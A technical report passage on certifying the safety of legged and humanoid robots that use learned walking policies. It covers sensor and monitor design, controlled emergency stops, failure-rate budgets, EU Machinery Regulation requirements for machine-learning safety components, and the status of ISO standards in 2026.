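The monitor needs a sensor path that a certifier can trust from the lens to the stop command. If it shares a lidar and a map with the policy, both will miss an object that is missing from the map. Manufacturers sell laser scanners with a certified performance level for this purpose, but a typical one scans a single flat plane, which tilts with the robot as it walks. With the scanner 0.3 metres above the floor, a forward pitch of 10 degrees makes the beam hit the floor 1.7 metres ahead. A backward pitch of 10 degrees raises the beam to 0.57 metres at the required range of 1.52 metres, high enough to pass over a crawling child.

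The backup is a bigger problem because a quadruped in mid-stride needs a balance controller to stop, whereas a wheeled robot can use a brake. On many robots in this field, that controller is a learned walking policy. Simplex can then exempt the navigation policy or the reflex from certification, but not the walking policy, which is part of the safety function because it carries out the stop. A conventional walking controller could replace it as the backup if it could take over at any point in a stride that the learned policy had begun.

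A policy that sets joint targets directly makes this harder because it may launch the robot into a jump, during which no controller can brake. The monitor would have to detect such states in advance, which means tracking the 36-dimensional state that the disc model was meant to avoid.

The failure rates of all these parts add up, because any one of them can make the stop fail. Suppose the scanner has 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the monitor's computer 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the motor electronics 2 × 10⁻⁷. Level d then leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the stopping manoeuvre. If the monitor orders one stop an hour, the robot may fall or overrun in no more than four stops out of ten million.

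### Emergency stop and falling

On most machines an emergency stop can end by cutting the power, but a legged robot without power collapses. In free fall, a trunk 0.3 metres above the floor would hit it in about a quarter of a second, and a humanoid 1.3 metres tall can land on anyone within about 1.3 metres. Locking the joints would not keep a humanoid up for long. In the pendulum model, a mass 0.8 metres up that starts 2 cm off balance is 40 cm off balance after about one second.

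The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has several requirements that bear on this:

- An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger or permit protective movements.
- After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned. If operation requires a stop with the power on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.
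- An interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The machine must be stable enough to avoid overturning or falling.

A quadruped could meet the first two with a controlled stop, in which it takes its last steps, lowers its trunk to the floor and only then cuts the power. The balance controller has to work until the trunk is down, so the safety case must cover the robot's software even for an emergency stop. An empty battery or a broken power cable would prevent this sequence unless a reserve supply kept the legs working long enough for the robot to sit down. Motors that resist movement when unpowered could slow a quadruped's collapse, but a biped would still topple.

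Under the regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A detailed standard would need to define how close is close enough for a humanoid, but no published standard yet does this for legged robots. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the ISO working group, presents loss of stability as the special challenge of humanoids.

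### The law on learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists the categories with the strictest assessment, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers of Part A products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For Part B, which includes separately sold devices that detect people, manufacturers may assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the requirements.

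The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers policies that learn in simulation and never change afterwards, as most in robotics do. Intertek (2025), a testing company, favours a reading based on what the system can do, not only on when it learns, which could include a frozen network. A manufacturer whose learned walking policy carries out the emergency stop might then need a notified body, even if an ordinary program does the monitoring.

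Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the editors of the Commission's guide had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions and were still finishing the one on autonomous mobile machines. The Commission's guide will not be binding even when it is finished.

The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, so a reflex that makes the robot jump further than the free floor allows would be a problem. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Neither operators nor the machine itself may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A certifier might reasonably ask whether this applies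 to filters that adjust their own margins during operation, such as the one by Lin and colleagues.

A change to the EU's AI Act has moved most of the remaining obligations into machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from the Act's direct technical requirements for high-risk systems. Recital 42 of the omnibus requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because workers may be injured or killed if an AI-based safety function fails. EUROGIP regards the change as a reorganisation of duties and says its effect will depend on the text the Commission adopts.

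### Published standards and drafts

The relevant safety standard depends on where the robot works. The current ISO 10218-1, *Robotics* (2025), covers industrial robots and excludes service robots in places open to the public. Legged robots on industrial sites will come under ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers quadrupeds, bipeds and balancing wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. If the corridor is in a hospital or shopping centre, the relevant standard is ISO 13482. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots and the conditions for physical contact with people.

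| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Safety of industrial robots | Published |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Safety of personal care robots | Published; the new edition for service robots is a final draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Safety of legged and balancing robots on industrial sites | Committee draft |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI and functional safety | Published as a technical report, which sets no requirements |
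| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Successor to TR 5469 | In preparation |
| ISO 18646-5:2026 | Locomotion of legged robots | Published; performance only |

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026) still listed ISO 25785-1 and the new ISO 13482 as unpublished. The successor to the AI report is meant to turn guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 of the successor sets requirements for the same uses of AI as the report and is to be read together with existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

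The last row is the standard that made the news in September 2026. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* ("The world's first standard for walking robots"), reported tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles for humanoids and robot dogs. The standard is Part 5 of ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026), and its scope explicitly rules out using it to verify or validate safety requirements. A buyer should therefore accept good results in these tests as evidence that a robot walks well, but not that it is safe near people.

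### Whether to admit learned components

Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, argues in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that being clever on average does not make a machine safe in the worst case. His company combines AI with independent safety-critical control systems. Hsu and colleagues similarly treat a learned policy as an untrusted oracle under a supervisor. Sha argued for Simplex because it lets engineers verify a simple controller thoroughly and still benefit from a complex one they cannot verify.

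Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit puts more weight on experience. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that Cass thinks a company earns trust by showing how its robots learn from every failure and unexpected situation, and that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake. iMerit has a commercial interest in this view, as Generative Bionics has in the other. The proposal also conflicts with the use of statistical evidence, because each retraining makes that evidence out of date. Lin and Bansal's bounds are closer to what a certifier could use, since they apply to a fixed controller and state a confidence level, but so far they come from simulation.

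The EU's legislators allow learned safety functions on condition that a third party assesses them. There are good technical reasons for allowing them. A camera that recognises people almost certainly uses a neural network, and a conventional scanner may miss the crawling child. Excluding learned components also doesn't guarantee that a filter is reliable, as Kim's crowd simulations showed.

In 2026, the stronger case for the corridor robot uses a conventional monitor to detect people and keeps the learned reflex outside the safety function. The safety function would still include the learned walking policy, but the case would only have to show that the robot can stop without falling or overrunning. That is much easier to test than avoidance in general. Showing a failure rate below four in ten million stops takes about 7.5 million stops without a failure. If each stop takes ten seconds, 100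 robots would need about nine days of continuous testing, not counting repairs. The policy would have to stay unchanged throughout, and the tests would have to cover the floors, speeds and points in the stride at which the monitor might trigger a stop.
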